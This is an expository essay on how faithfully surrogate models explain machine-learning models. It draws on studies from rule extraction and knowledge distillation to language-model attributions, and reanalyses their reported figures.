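Language models are harder to imitate locally because a word's effect often depends on other words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive weights, as the linear formula did for "bad", but miss the double negative.

SPEX adds terms for combinations of words. One extra term is enough for the two-word example, since

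0.5 − 0.2 × (not) − 0.4 × (bad) + 1.0 × (both)

matches all four outputs exactly and gives each word a negative weight on its own. The difficulty is finding the few combinations that matter in a long text. A text of 1,000 words has almost half a million pairs, so SPEX uses a technique from error-correcting codes to choose which words to mask, and then works out the important combinations from the model's responses.

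Kang and colleagues measured fidelity, which they call faithfulness, as R² on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. They tested one model that classified film reviews and another that answered questions about longer passages. On long inputs, their method, SPEX, reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that don't account for combinations of parts of the text.

This test is less local than it may seem. Kang and colleagues weight all possible masks equally in their definition of R², so an average test case is missing half of its words or sentences. A surrogate could do well on such fragments but less well on the small edits a reader is likely to have in mind. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original.

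Linear surrogates of large language models can have low fidelity. *LAMP* (2025) builds them from features expressed in ordinary language instead of individual words, and reports an average R² of 0.20 to 0.30 for the model Mistral Large on three datasets, so on average they leave 70 to 80% of the variation in the model's probabilities unexplained. LIME's scores were comparable. *LAMP* also notes that adding features to a linear surrogate can never lower its R² on the data used to fit it, so the number of features matters when comparing scores.

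When a model writes text or edits images, there may be no single number for a surrogate to predict, so researchers have to create one. For question answering, Kang and colleagues measured how likely the model was to give its original answer after they masked part of the input. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) measures the distance between the original output and the output for a changed prompt, and trains a surrogate to predict that distance. For images, it calculates the distance with DINOv2, a separate neural network that represents pictures as lists of numbers. The fidelity score therefore depends on which images DINOv2 represents similarly, and a surrogate can't explain a change in the image that doesn't affect this distance.

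Researchers can also compare attributions directly when the surrogate is a language model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removes one part of the input at a time and checks whether the same parts affect the outputs of both an open model and the closed model it stands in for. It scores this separately from agreement in predictions, because two models can give the same outputs while relying on different parts of the input.

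## Should a surrogate match the model or the correct answers?

Local and global fidelity scores both measure agreement with the original model, so a surrogate scores higher when it repeats the model's mistakes and lower when it corrects them. The 1995 criteria for extracted rules also included accuracy. Where the original model is wrong, a surrogate cannot both match it and be correct.

### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

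Zhou encountered this problem with an algorithm that he and two colleagues published in 2003. One configuration extracted rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another extracted rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity. He had no reason to prefer either under the existing criteria.

One new test case that the network gets wrong is enough to make his argument. The rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and fidelity if they give the correct one. Several researchers had found that extracted rules were more accurate on new cases than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's.

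Zhou's solution is to separate two purposes that researchers had confused:

- Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for an accurate model that people can read. The network is only a tool for producing it, so fidelity doesn't matter.
- Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to show how a trained network works. Fidelity is essential, and accuracy doesn't matter.

Consistency and comprehensibility apply to both purposes. When the purpose is to understand a network, Zhou considers rules that are more accurate than the network undesirable, because they don't show how it works. For example, a lender couldn't use a surrogate to find the applicants its model wrongly rejects if the surrogate correctly approves them.

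Zhou thought the main purpose was to produce an accurate, readable model, since people use networks only where other methods are less accurate. But the purpose of using a surrogate to explain another model is to understand that model, so by his reasoning researchers should judge the surrogate on fidelity.

A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy conflict only on cases that the original model gets wrong, because agreeing with the model on any case it gets right raises both.

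### How many mistakes did Trepan's trees copy?

For yes-or-no tasks, published fidelity and accuracy figures are enough to calculate how many of the original model's mistakes a surrogate copied. Two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of cases that only the original model gets right, and b the share that only the surrogate gets right. Then

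a + b = 1 − fidelity

a − b = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the surrogate

Half the difference between these two quantities is b. The surrogate copies all of the original model's mistakes except those in b, so

share of mistakes copied = 1 − b ÷ error rate of the original model

Craven and Shavlik reported the figures needed to do this for Trepan. The heart-disease records grade the disease from 0 to 4, but according to UCI's *Heart Disease* (1988), experiments have concentrated on whether it is present or absent. The other three tasks also appear to have two classes: whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter, whether it codes for protein, and which party a member of Congress belongs to. The figures below are calculated from Craven and Shavlik's published results.

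| Task | Network's error rate | Only network right (a) | Only tree right (b) | Agreement where network is right | Agreement where network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 15.5% | 4.30% | 1.60% | 95% | 90% |
| Promoters | 9.4% | 8.65% | 5.65% | 90% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 5.9% | 5.15% | 2.45% | 95% | 58% |
| Voting | 7.8% | 2.75% | 1.35% | 97% | 83% |

The heart-disease tree copied about 90% of its network's mistakes, so it was almost as good a guide to the network's failures as to its successes. The promoter tree copied only about 40%. A biologist who used that tree to find where the network fails would miss most of the failures, and could not tell this from the overall fidelity of 85.7%.

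Trepan learns only from the network's outputs, so it could not correct mistakes deliberately. It probably corrected some of the promoter network's mistakes because a small tree reproduces the broad patterns in a network's outputs and loses the exceptions, and many of this network's mistakes were exceptions. Losing them would help someone who only wanted an accurate tree, but the tree also lost many of the network's correct answers and was less accurate than the network overall.

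Some shared mistakes would occur without distillation, because certain cases are hard for every model. If the promoter tree's mistakes had been independent of the network's, the tree would still have repeated about 12% of the network's mistakes, which is the tree's own error rate. A tree trained on the correct labels would probably repeat more. Craven and Shavlik don't report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks, so the share of repeated mistakes that distillation caused is unknown.

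### Distilled networks that disagree with their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) controlled for this kind of coincidence in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a study of distillation from one neural network, the teacher, to another, the student. They distilled a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher, then checked how often it agreed with the first teacher. This control was needed because any two accurate models must agree often. If one model is right on 75% of cases and another on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained to copy the other.

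In their tests on images, the unrelated students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as the students that had learned from it. Much of the apparent fidelity therefore came from both networks being right. The same control would show how much of a surrogate tree's 92% fidelity score came from imitation.

Many of the students had the same design as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible and their failure to match is surprising. With a small network that recognised handwritten digits, agreement exceeded 99% once the student had enough examples. With ResNet-56, a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added thousands of artificial images.

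On the photographs, a student could be more accurate than its teacher, but only by copying it imperfectly. As the researchers added images, agreement rose but the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When they used three networks together as the teacher, both agreement and accuracy rose.

The difference is partly explained by a, the share of cases where only the teacher is right, and b, the share where only the student is right. For any number of classes, a − b equals the teacher's accuracy minus the student's. If the teacher is much more accurate, a is much larger than b. Then, when exactly one model is right, it is usually the teacher, and removing disagreements tends to make the student more accurate. If the student is already more accurate than the teacher, b is larger than a, and copying the teacher more closely tends to make the student less accurate.

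Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause of the low fidelity. Larger students hardly helped, and more varied training images helped only slightly. The best agreement with a teacher made of five networks was 86%. The main problem was that students often didn't match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. With ResNet-20, a smaller network, agreement on those images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

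They then started students from a mixture of the teacher's weights (its adjustable numbers) and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the mixture, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. At 25% or less, it settled on a different solution. A faithful copy was therefore possible, but training didn't reach it from an ordinary starting point.

This diagnosis may not apply to surrogate trees, which algorithms build one split at a time. The small size of a tree with 15 branching points is a more obvious obstacle to fidelity. But the results show that training on a model's outputs doesn't guarantee high fidelity, even when the copy is no simpler than the model.

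Standard distillation often doesn't aim for fidelity alone. It minimises

α × (error against the correct labels) + (1 − α) × (error against the teacher's outputs)

where α is between 0 and 1. Any α above 0 rewards the student for correcting the teacher. This may be sensible for an engineer who wants a good small model, but it is the compromise between the two targets that Zhou rejected. Stanton and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments so that correct labels wouldn't affect the results, and a surrogate meant as an explanation needs the same setting.

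### Distilled language models

There is similar evidence for language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 sets of reasoning and instruction tasks. Distillation improved the smallest students' average performance by up to 10%, but the largest students' by only about 1.3%.

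On four of the six sets of mathematics problems, the students' performance did not correlate significantly with how often they gave the teacher's answer. On the other two, the correlation was negative (−0.63 and −0.37). The students still needed a usable signal from the teacher, since adding heavy random noise to its outputs reduced one student's mathematics score from 56% to 6%.

The negative correlations are hard to interpret. The paper's tables label the measured quantity "student performance", but its text describes two of them as showing the improvement from distillation. If these correlations also use improvement, they may partly reflect student size, because small students improved the most and tended to agree more with their teachers. If they use final accuracy, a negative correlation would be strange on problems where the teacher is usually right.

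Ramesh and colleagues also compared the students' written reasoning with the teachers' using BLEU, a score based on shared words and phrases. The scores did not correlate significantly with performance on any set of problems. The researchers conclude that distillation can transfer a teacher's ability without its way of reasoning. BLEU is a weak test of that claim, because the same steps can be written in different words. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same ranking, but it too compares only the models' written text.

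### When the surrogate does worse than a direct model

A surrogate can also fit its model closely and still predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared three models of medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear formula trained directly on the costs, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as R² against the network's outputs, was 0.92.

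| Model | R² against actual costs |
| --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula trained on costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over a linear model comes from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses. That could explain why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear formula, which can't express non-linear patterns either.

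A short calculation shows what would happen with an ideal network. Suppose the network gave the true average cost, m, for people with each combination of features. For any formula g and actual costs y, the average squared error would then split into two parts:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²]

E is the average over all people. The first part doesn't depend on g, so the linear formula that best fits the network would also best fit the costs, making the surrogate and the direct formula identical. The surrogate's R² against actual costs would be its fidelity times the network's R², or 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80. This is close to the direct formula's 0.78 but far from 0.67.

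The surrogate's shortfall must therefore come from errors in the network, the sampling of the data, or differences in how the two formulas were fitted. Errors in the network probably don't explain all of it. The network left 13% of the variation in costs unexplained, and the gap between the two linear formulas is 11% of the variation. If the network's errors caused the whole gap, a simple linear correction would remove most of those errors and raise its R² to about 0.98. Such an easy improvement seems implausible, and Eshbaugh gives no margins of error for the insurance figures, so chance may have played a large part. This makes the example weak evidence about where the network's advantage lies.

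Eshbaugh also tested a network and its linear surrogate on Californian house prices. Both learned from homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and Eshbaugh then tried them on the poorest and richest 10% as well. (The surrogate's errors for the middle and highest groups are calculated from the reported differences.)

| Test homes | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's RMSE against prices | Surrogate's RMSE against prices |
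| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate had about the same fidelity for the middle and highest groups, but it predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle group and somewhat better in the highest. Someone checking only fidelity would not have noticed that the network was less reliable for expensive areas. However, a surrogate with an R² of 0.65 misses about a third of the variation in the network's outputs, so this example doesn't show that a very faithful explanation can mislead.

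The drop in R² to 0.29 for the poorest homes is also ambiguous. Eshbaugh attributes it to highly non-linear behaviour in that range, but it would also fall if the network's predictions varied less among poorer homes.

These results matter most to people who study a model to learn about the world, a purpose that doesn't fit clearly into Zhou's division. Craven and Shavlik hoped that readable versions of networks would show scientists patterns they hadn't noticed. A doctor who reads a surrogate for that reason needs the surrogate to match the network and the network's predictions about the disease to be correct. Fidelity measures only whether the surrogate matches the network.

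### Agents that act repeatedly

Choosing a target is more complicated when the original model is an agent, a system that takes one action after another, such as a program that drives a car. Bewley (2020) applied Zhou's argument to this case in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*.

Researchers usually have no list of correct actions to check an agent against, so they measure its value, the total reward it can expect to collect. High value doesn't imply high fidelity, because a faithful surrogate of a driving agent that often crashes would also crash often and have low value. Even equal value doesn't guarantee fidelity, since two drivers can reach their destinations equally often by different routes.

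Fidelity has several meanings too, depending on the situations in which researchers compare the two agents. Bewley describes three options:

- situations that the original agent encounters when it is in control, which is closest to an ordinary test set;
- situations that the surrogate would encounter if it were in control;
- situations chosen for a particular question, such as those shortly before a collision.

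If the original agent rarely comes close to crashing, near-collisions will hardly affect a score based on its normal driving, even if someone wants the surrogate mainly to understand crashes.

The surrogate and the original face different situations because small disagreements compound. Suppose a surrogate driver chooses the original's action 99% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that it matches the original 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After one different choice, the car is in a slightly different position, and the surrogate must choose in a situation the original may never have faced. Some differences will be harmless, but others will take the two cars further and further apart.

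Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller for comparing the actions of the controller and its surrogate at the same moments in separate runs. The cars may have been in different positions at those moments, so even a perfect surrogate could look wrong because it was reacting correctly to a different situation.

One of his examples of fidelity and performance diverging comes from his own paper, *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020), which built decision trees to imitate two controllers in a traffic simulator. Eleven vehicles drove around tracks with junctions, and at every step the controller chose one of five levels of acceleration for each vehicle. The researchers wrote both controllers by hand. One was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a tree could copy it exactly, but the other included a feedback formula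 that no finite tree could copy exactly.

They trained the trees on 125,000 recorded decisions and pruned them to various sizes. Even the smallest trees matched the controllers' actions more than 90% of the time on average. The paper calls this agreement "accuracy", but it is fidelity, because it measures how often the trees matched the controllers. The researchers also let the trees drive and measured the time between failures, which were collisions or jams that stopped all traffic.

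Bewley later wrote that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, although the largest matched over 99.9% of actions in a test set. The 99.9% figure must be for the controller that was itself a tree, because agreement with the other controller levelled off at about 97.5%.

Bewley and colleagues are more cautious in the original study. They found that failures broadly followed fidelity, with medium-sized trees as an exception. They suggest that a tree with fewer leaves may change its acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. Failures were also rare, averaging one or two for the tree-like controller and three or four for the other across a wide range of tree sizes. A twofold difference between such small numbers could be due to chance.

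The same experiment gives clearer evidence that the choice of situations matters. Trees trained only on the largest track worked well on the other tracks, but those trained only on the smallest did badly. The researchers think the smallest track produced too few different arrangements of vehicles for a tree to learn all the important parts of the controllers' behaviour.

Bewley also discusses a surrogate tree for an agent that played a Mario game. The tree collected about 30% less reward than the agent, and increasing its depth from six levels to seven didn't help, though it doubled the tree's size. He takes this as evidence that training for fidelity doesn't bring high reward. But he gives no fidelity figures for the two depths, so the extra level may not have improved the imitation.

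He advises committing to one purpose from the start. People who want a readable agent should use the original as a teacher, measure the new agent's reward, and discard the original once the new agent is good enough. (Some researchers argue for replacing opaque models altogether.) People who want to understand the original should instead treat the surrogate as a scientific instrument and not put it in control.

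That last recommendation may be too strict. A surrogate's crash rate is a poor measure of its fidelity, but a large difference between its crash rate and the model's would show that some of their few disagreements occur in situations where they matter. Researchers could then check the surrogate's fidelity in those situations directly.

### One model for each target

Researchers can train one readable model on the original model's outputs and another on the correct answers, then compare the two. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Distill-and-Compare* to examine risk scores, such as a borrower's predicted risk of default. They designed it for auditors who can't query the original model and have only a set of past cases, with the score and the actual outcome for each.

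The mimic model is a surrogate trained to predict the scores, and the outcome model is trained to predict the actual outcomes. Both are additive, so an auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's to see at which ages the score assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

Using the same kind of model and the same data for both makes the comparison fairer. If additive models are too simple for the task, both will have the same limitation, so differences between them are more likely to reflect differences between the scores and the outcomes. The scores and outcomes also need a common scale. The Chicago police's risk score, for example, hardly tracked actual risk below 350 but rose sharply with it above that, so Tan and colleagues converted the scores before training the mimic model.

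They tested the method on two scores that were at least partly known. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered these three weights and gave the other features zero weight.

The other was the Chicago score, which predicted involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and stated that the score used only 8 of them. The mimic model gave almost no weight to the 8 unused features, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give them weight, so they contained information about shootings that the score had left out. A single surrogate trained on a mixture of scores and outcomes would have made this difference harder to see.

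Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences but disagreed about the youngest defendants, to whom the mimic model assigned low risk although the outcomes showed high risk. The mimic model also assigned more risk to African Americans and less to white defendants than the outcomes supported. The researchers caution that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes too, so the "correct answers" aren't a neutral standard.

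The mimic model's low fidelity weakens these findings. Its RMSE was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better, so a more complex surrogate wouldn't have solved the problem. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from their data, and devised a test. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the correlation was close to zero. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but not the outcome.

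A feature missing from the mimic model's data could also distort the curves. If COMPAS used such a feature, and it was more common in one racial group, the mimic model might attribute its effect to race. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model race and sex as inputs, even for scores that might not use them, because a score can be biased through related features such as income. A racial difference in the mimic model is therefore a reason to investigate COMPAS further, but it doesn't show that COMPAS took race as an input.

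## Can a surrogate agree with a model for different reasons?

A surrogate can match nearly all of a model's outputs while using different features, because features in real data are often correlated. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who own a home and rejects everyone else, while its surrogate approves applicants who have home insurance. If 98% of the applicants in the lender's records have both or neither, the surrogate has a fidelity of 98%.

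The surrogate would still mislead an applicant who acted on it. Someone who insured the contents of a rented flat would now get a "yes" from the surrogate and the same "no" as before from the model. Changing the features one at a time separates the two completely:

| Change to an applicant's record | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch home ownership only | always changes | never changes |
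| Switch insurance only | never changes | always changes |
| Switch both | always changes | always changes |

Comparing outputs on existing records can distinguish the surrogate from the model only on the 2% of records where the features differ. A sample of 100 records has a 13% chance of containing none of these. Even in a large sample, the disagreement between outputs looks like the ordinary imprecision of a simple model. If the features coincided in every record, adding more records would not help.

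Changing an input creates the combinations that the records lack. If an auditor switches home ownership in one record and the model's output changes, the model must use home ownership for at least that applicant. The auditor is in effect testing the model on a different input distribution. If all four combinations of the two features were equally common, the surrogate's fidelity would be 50%.

Trepan draws each feature separately, so it would produce many insured people without homes, and the model's answers for them would lead the tree to test home ownership. Bastani and colleagues' more realistic sampling would produce few such people, which makes it less useful for finding out which features the model uses, though it describes the model's usual behaviour better.

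### Law students and a bail model

Which features a model uses matters a great deal when one of them is race. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how law students judged a model when shown surrogates that mentioned different features. The data described about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features each. The task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime.

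The researchers asked 47 students which features such a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored both of the wanted features. Its predictions were correct for 83% of defendants.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

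| What the student saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

The second and third surrogates differ by less than one percentage point in fidelity, yet trust in the same model was 10% with one and 88% with the other. Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The students' written reasons also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared. Someone who can choose among equally faithful explanations can therefore make a model look fairer than it is.

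The students apparently inferred that the model didn't use a feature because the explanation left it out. That doesn't follow when other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that in the extreme case, where two features are perfectly correlated, the explanation can use one while the model uses the other and still have 100% fidelity.

In a follow-up, six students explored the model with an interactive tool that could show how it treated people of different races or genders. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that the tool works, but asking about race directly is a sensible precaution.

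### What attributions add

An attribution could have shown that the lender's surrogate works differently from the model, since home ownership has a large effect on the model's output and none on the surrogate's. LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's outputs on altered inputs, so two models that gave identical outputs on every possible input would have identical attributions. If two models' outputs match on the test records but their attributions differ, the models must give different outputs on some of the altered inputs.

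Comparing attributions tests fidelity beyond the records and shows which features are responsible for any difference, but it doesn't show what procedure the model uses internally. For example, Craven's three rules are unsound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense but would have the same attributions as the five-input network.

### Eleven language models

*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Philippe Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, compares predictions, attributions and internal signals across language models. Outsiders can send text to a closed model and read its output but can't inspect its internals, so researchers often study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. The open model is the surrogate here. It may be as complex as the original and was not trained to imitate it.

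The eleven models came from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. Chlenski and colleagues measured each model's log-odds, the logarithm of its probability for "true" minus the logarithm of its probability for "false". A model that assigns a probability of 90% to "true" and 10% to "false" has log-odds of about 2.2.

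They compared three things for each pair of models:

- *Predictions* are the log-odds for each question.
- *Attributions* are the changes in log-odds when the researchers delete one sentence of the prompt and ask again.
- *Internal signals* include attention, which is the weight a model gives to each part of the text, and the change that a deletion causes in the model's final internal representation, a long list of numbers. Only open models allow these measurements.

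Agreement is the squared correlation between the two models' values. Unlike the R² used to score surrogates above, it ignores differences in scale, so the score would be 1 even if one model's log-odds were always double the other's.

| What the researchers compared on BoolQ | Median agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Attributions, deleting sentences | 0.451 |
| Attributions, deleting single words | 0.168 |
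| Average attention (open models) | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change (open models) | 0.843 |
| Direction of the internal change (open models) | 0.201 |

In all 55 pairs of models, the two models' predictions agreed more closely than their sentence attributions did. Across seven test settings, which included other question sets, the same was true in 360 of 385 comparisons.

The internal signals show how two models can respond similarly to a deletion and still change their answers differently. If Δz is the change in the representation and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

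change in log-odds = |Δz| × |v| × cos(Δz, v)

The models agreed on which deletions cause a large change, |Δz|, but much less on whether the change points towards "true" or "false", which the cosine measures. Some of the agreement on size is trivial, because deleting an instruction causes a large change in every model. For passage sentences alone, agreement on size falls from 0.843 to 0.599.

Attention was the most misleading signal. Two models' attention agreed almost perfectly, yet one model's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. This is partly because attention can't be negative, while a sentence's effect on an answer can be positive or negative. Average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the effects, regardless of direction.

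Chlenski and colleagues conclude that signals requiring the most access to a model can be the least informative about what drives its answers. Their results include an exception for passage sentences, where the size of one model's internal change explained about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions.

### Agreement within each answer

The abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* describes models that often give the same answer for different reasons. The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two scores are on different scales.

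Suppose two models have average log-odds of +5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and each model varies around those averages independently with a standard deviation of 2. If the two answers are equally common, the squared correlation over all questions is (25 ÷ 29)², or 0.74. Among questions with the same correct answer, it is zero, so the high overall score shows only that both models usually favor the correct answer.

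An attribution compares a model with itself on the same question, so the +5 or −5 cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores for questions with the same correct answer:

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
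| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows for "true", nearly disappears for "false", and reverses when both models are right. The last two rows also need some caution, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which can by itself lower a correlation. The figures are intended as a diagnostic.

Matching answers don't guarantee matching attributions, since an attribution agreement of 0.451 is far from perfect. But agreement on predictions is useful for choosing between surrogates, because the pairs of models that agreed most on predictions also tended to agree most on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

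### How much of the disagreement is noise?

To find out how much two models' attributions could agree by coincidence, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences that had the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from the two models. Agreement was still 0.175. Nearly all of this came from the question, because deleting it moves both models away from their answers, whatever the question was. For passage sentences, the shuffled agreement was only 0.017, compared with 0.404 for the real attributions, so they give a cleaner measure of whether two models rely on the same evidence.

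Random variation between runs limits how high agreement can be. The researchers ran every model five times and calculated that even the noisiest pair could have reached an agreement of 0.913, so this variation explains very little of the disagreement.

Variation between runs doesn't explain the low score for single words, because the open models gave exactly the same results every time and the agreement between them still fell from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. A surrogate may identify the right sentence for a closed model and still be a poor guide to which word in that sentence mattered.

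The gap was even larger when the researchers replaced the models' general instructions with various alternatives, using 400 harder questions about whether one statement follows from another. Average agreement in predictions was 0.480, but agreement in how the predictions shifted was 0.092. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.840 and 0.095. Two models can therefore agree closely under any one set of instructions but respond differently when the instructions change.

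### Explaining GPT-4o with an open model

An average over all questions may hide the cases where a surrogate works well. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. They then checked whether that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o.

In the top third of questions, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. In that top third, choosing a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time, so word overlap alone can explain much of the agreement. Results were similar for the other five models that the researchers could reach only through an interface, with agreement of 76% to 86%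 for the top third and 43% to 53% for the rest.

This ranking is practical because it uses only the open model. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not work as a substitute, since a model can be very confident without relying on any one sentence. Across the six target models, the match was typically 57% for the third of questions on which Qwen was most confident and 61% for the others.

The method works mainly for answers that the passage states outright. Qwen answered "true" to 82% to 86% of the questions in the top third. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, and deleting a sentence can't reveal that.

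A surrogate is also least useful for explaining errors it doesn't share. When a target model answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their most influential sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time in the top third. The match fell to between 40% and 49% when Qwen answered correctly. An auditor who wants to know why a closed model made a particular mistake should first check that the open model makes it too.

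All of these results come from tasks with a few fixed answers, while most people use language models to write free text. The measurements also need the log-probabilities of the possible answers, so the researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't expose them. The closed models they did include sometimes returned no log-probability for the less likely answer when the other answer was nearly certain, and the BoolQ scores exclude those cases. The noise estimates and the case study come from appendices that a language model largely wrote and the researchers checked and edited.

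### Borrowing explanations from a cheaper model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, report a more encouraging result for using one language model as a surrogate for another. A LIME explanation may take 1,000 queries, so they estimate that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers to long prompts would cost over $100. They instead compute the explanation on a small, cheap model and apply it to the expensive one.

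The small model must pass two checks before its explanations are used in place of the expensive model's. For each task, its explanations must first reach at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made directly from the expensive model, as tested on a sample. Then, for each input, both models must give the same answer. In the reported results, the small model's explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity and cut costs by up to 88%.

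Fidelity here is the formula's agreement with the expensive model on altered inputs. This test is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, but it does not compare the two sets of attributions. If the model's answer stays the same for most altered texts, formulas that weight the words differently can predict its outputs equally well.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the borrowed attributions were useful for shortening prompts. Worked examples add to the cost of a prompt, so the researchers deleted those ranked least important for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. On average across eight tasks, they could delete 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own attributions, 55% using borrowed ones, and 46% by deleting at random.

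The researchers describe this as 92% of the performance of GPT-4o's own explanations. But that figure includes what random deletion would achieve, for which an explanation deserves no credit. Measured by improvement over random deletion, the borrowed explanations achieved about 65% of what GPT-4o's own did. They were clearly useful, but the 92% figure overstates how interchangeable their rankings were with GPT-4o's own.

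### Does the type of model matter?

A surrogate is usually a different type of model from its original. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found that a difference in model type can affect attributions even when predictions match. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. It then compared their SHAP attributions (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) only on cases where all five models gave the same label.

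The rank correlation between attributions averaged 0.68 when both models were tree-based and 0.42 when one was tree-based and the other was the logistic regression. One reason is that a logistic regression can't represent an interaction between features, so it spreads the interaction's effect over the individual features.

In a dataset on incomes, the logistic regression's main features were education, sex and age, while those of XGBoost, a tree-based model, were marital status, family relationship and occupation. The relationship feature includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal many people's sex. Both models may have used information about sex, but an auditor looking for the word "sex" would find it only in the logistic regression's explanation.

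These results show a risk for surrogates without measuring it directly. Nobody trained the five models to imitate one another, so a distilled surrogate might agree more closely with its original. Two models that give a case the same label can also give it different probabilities, or different outputs on the altered versions of the case that SHAP uses.

Thackshanaramana attributes the whole gap to the type of model, because pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so each pair was probably the same model twice. In another comparison, neural networks agreed with each other (0.55) barely more than with trees or linear models (0.51). The type of model seems to be only part of the explanation.

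The evidence from surrogates of a computer simulation is more favourable. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* found that the surrogates with the most similar predictions also had the most similar SHAP attributions. This fits the rank correlation of 0.94 between language models' prediction and attribution scores. Researchers can also choose a simulation's inputs to prevent features from coinciding, which they can't do with a lender's past records. But the study compared the surrogates with each other, and they could all share the same mistake about the simulation.

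### Distilled models that use different evidence

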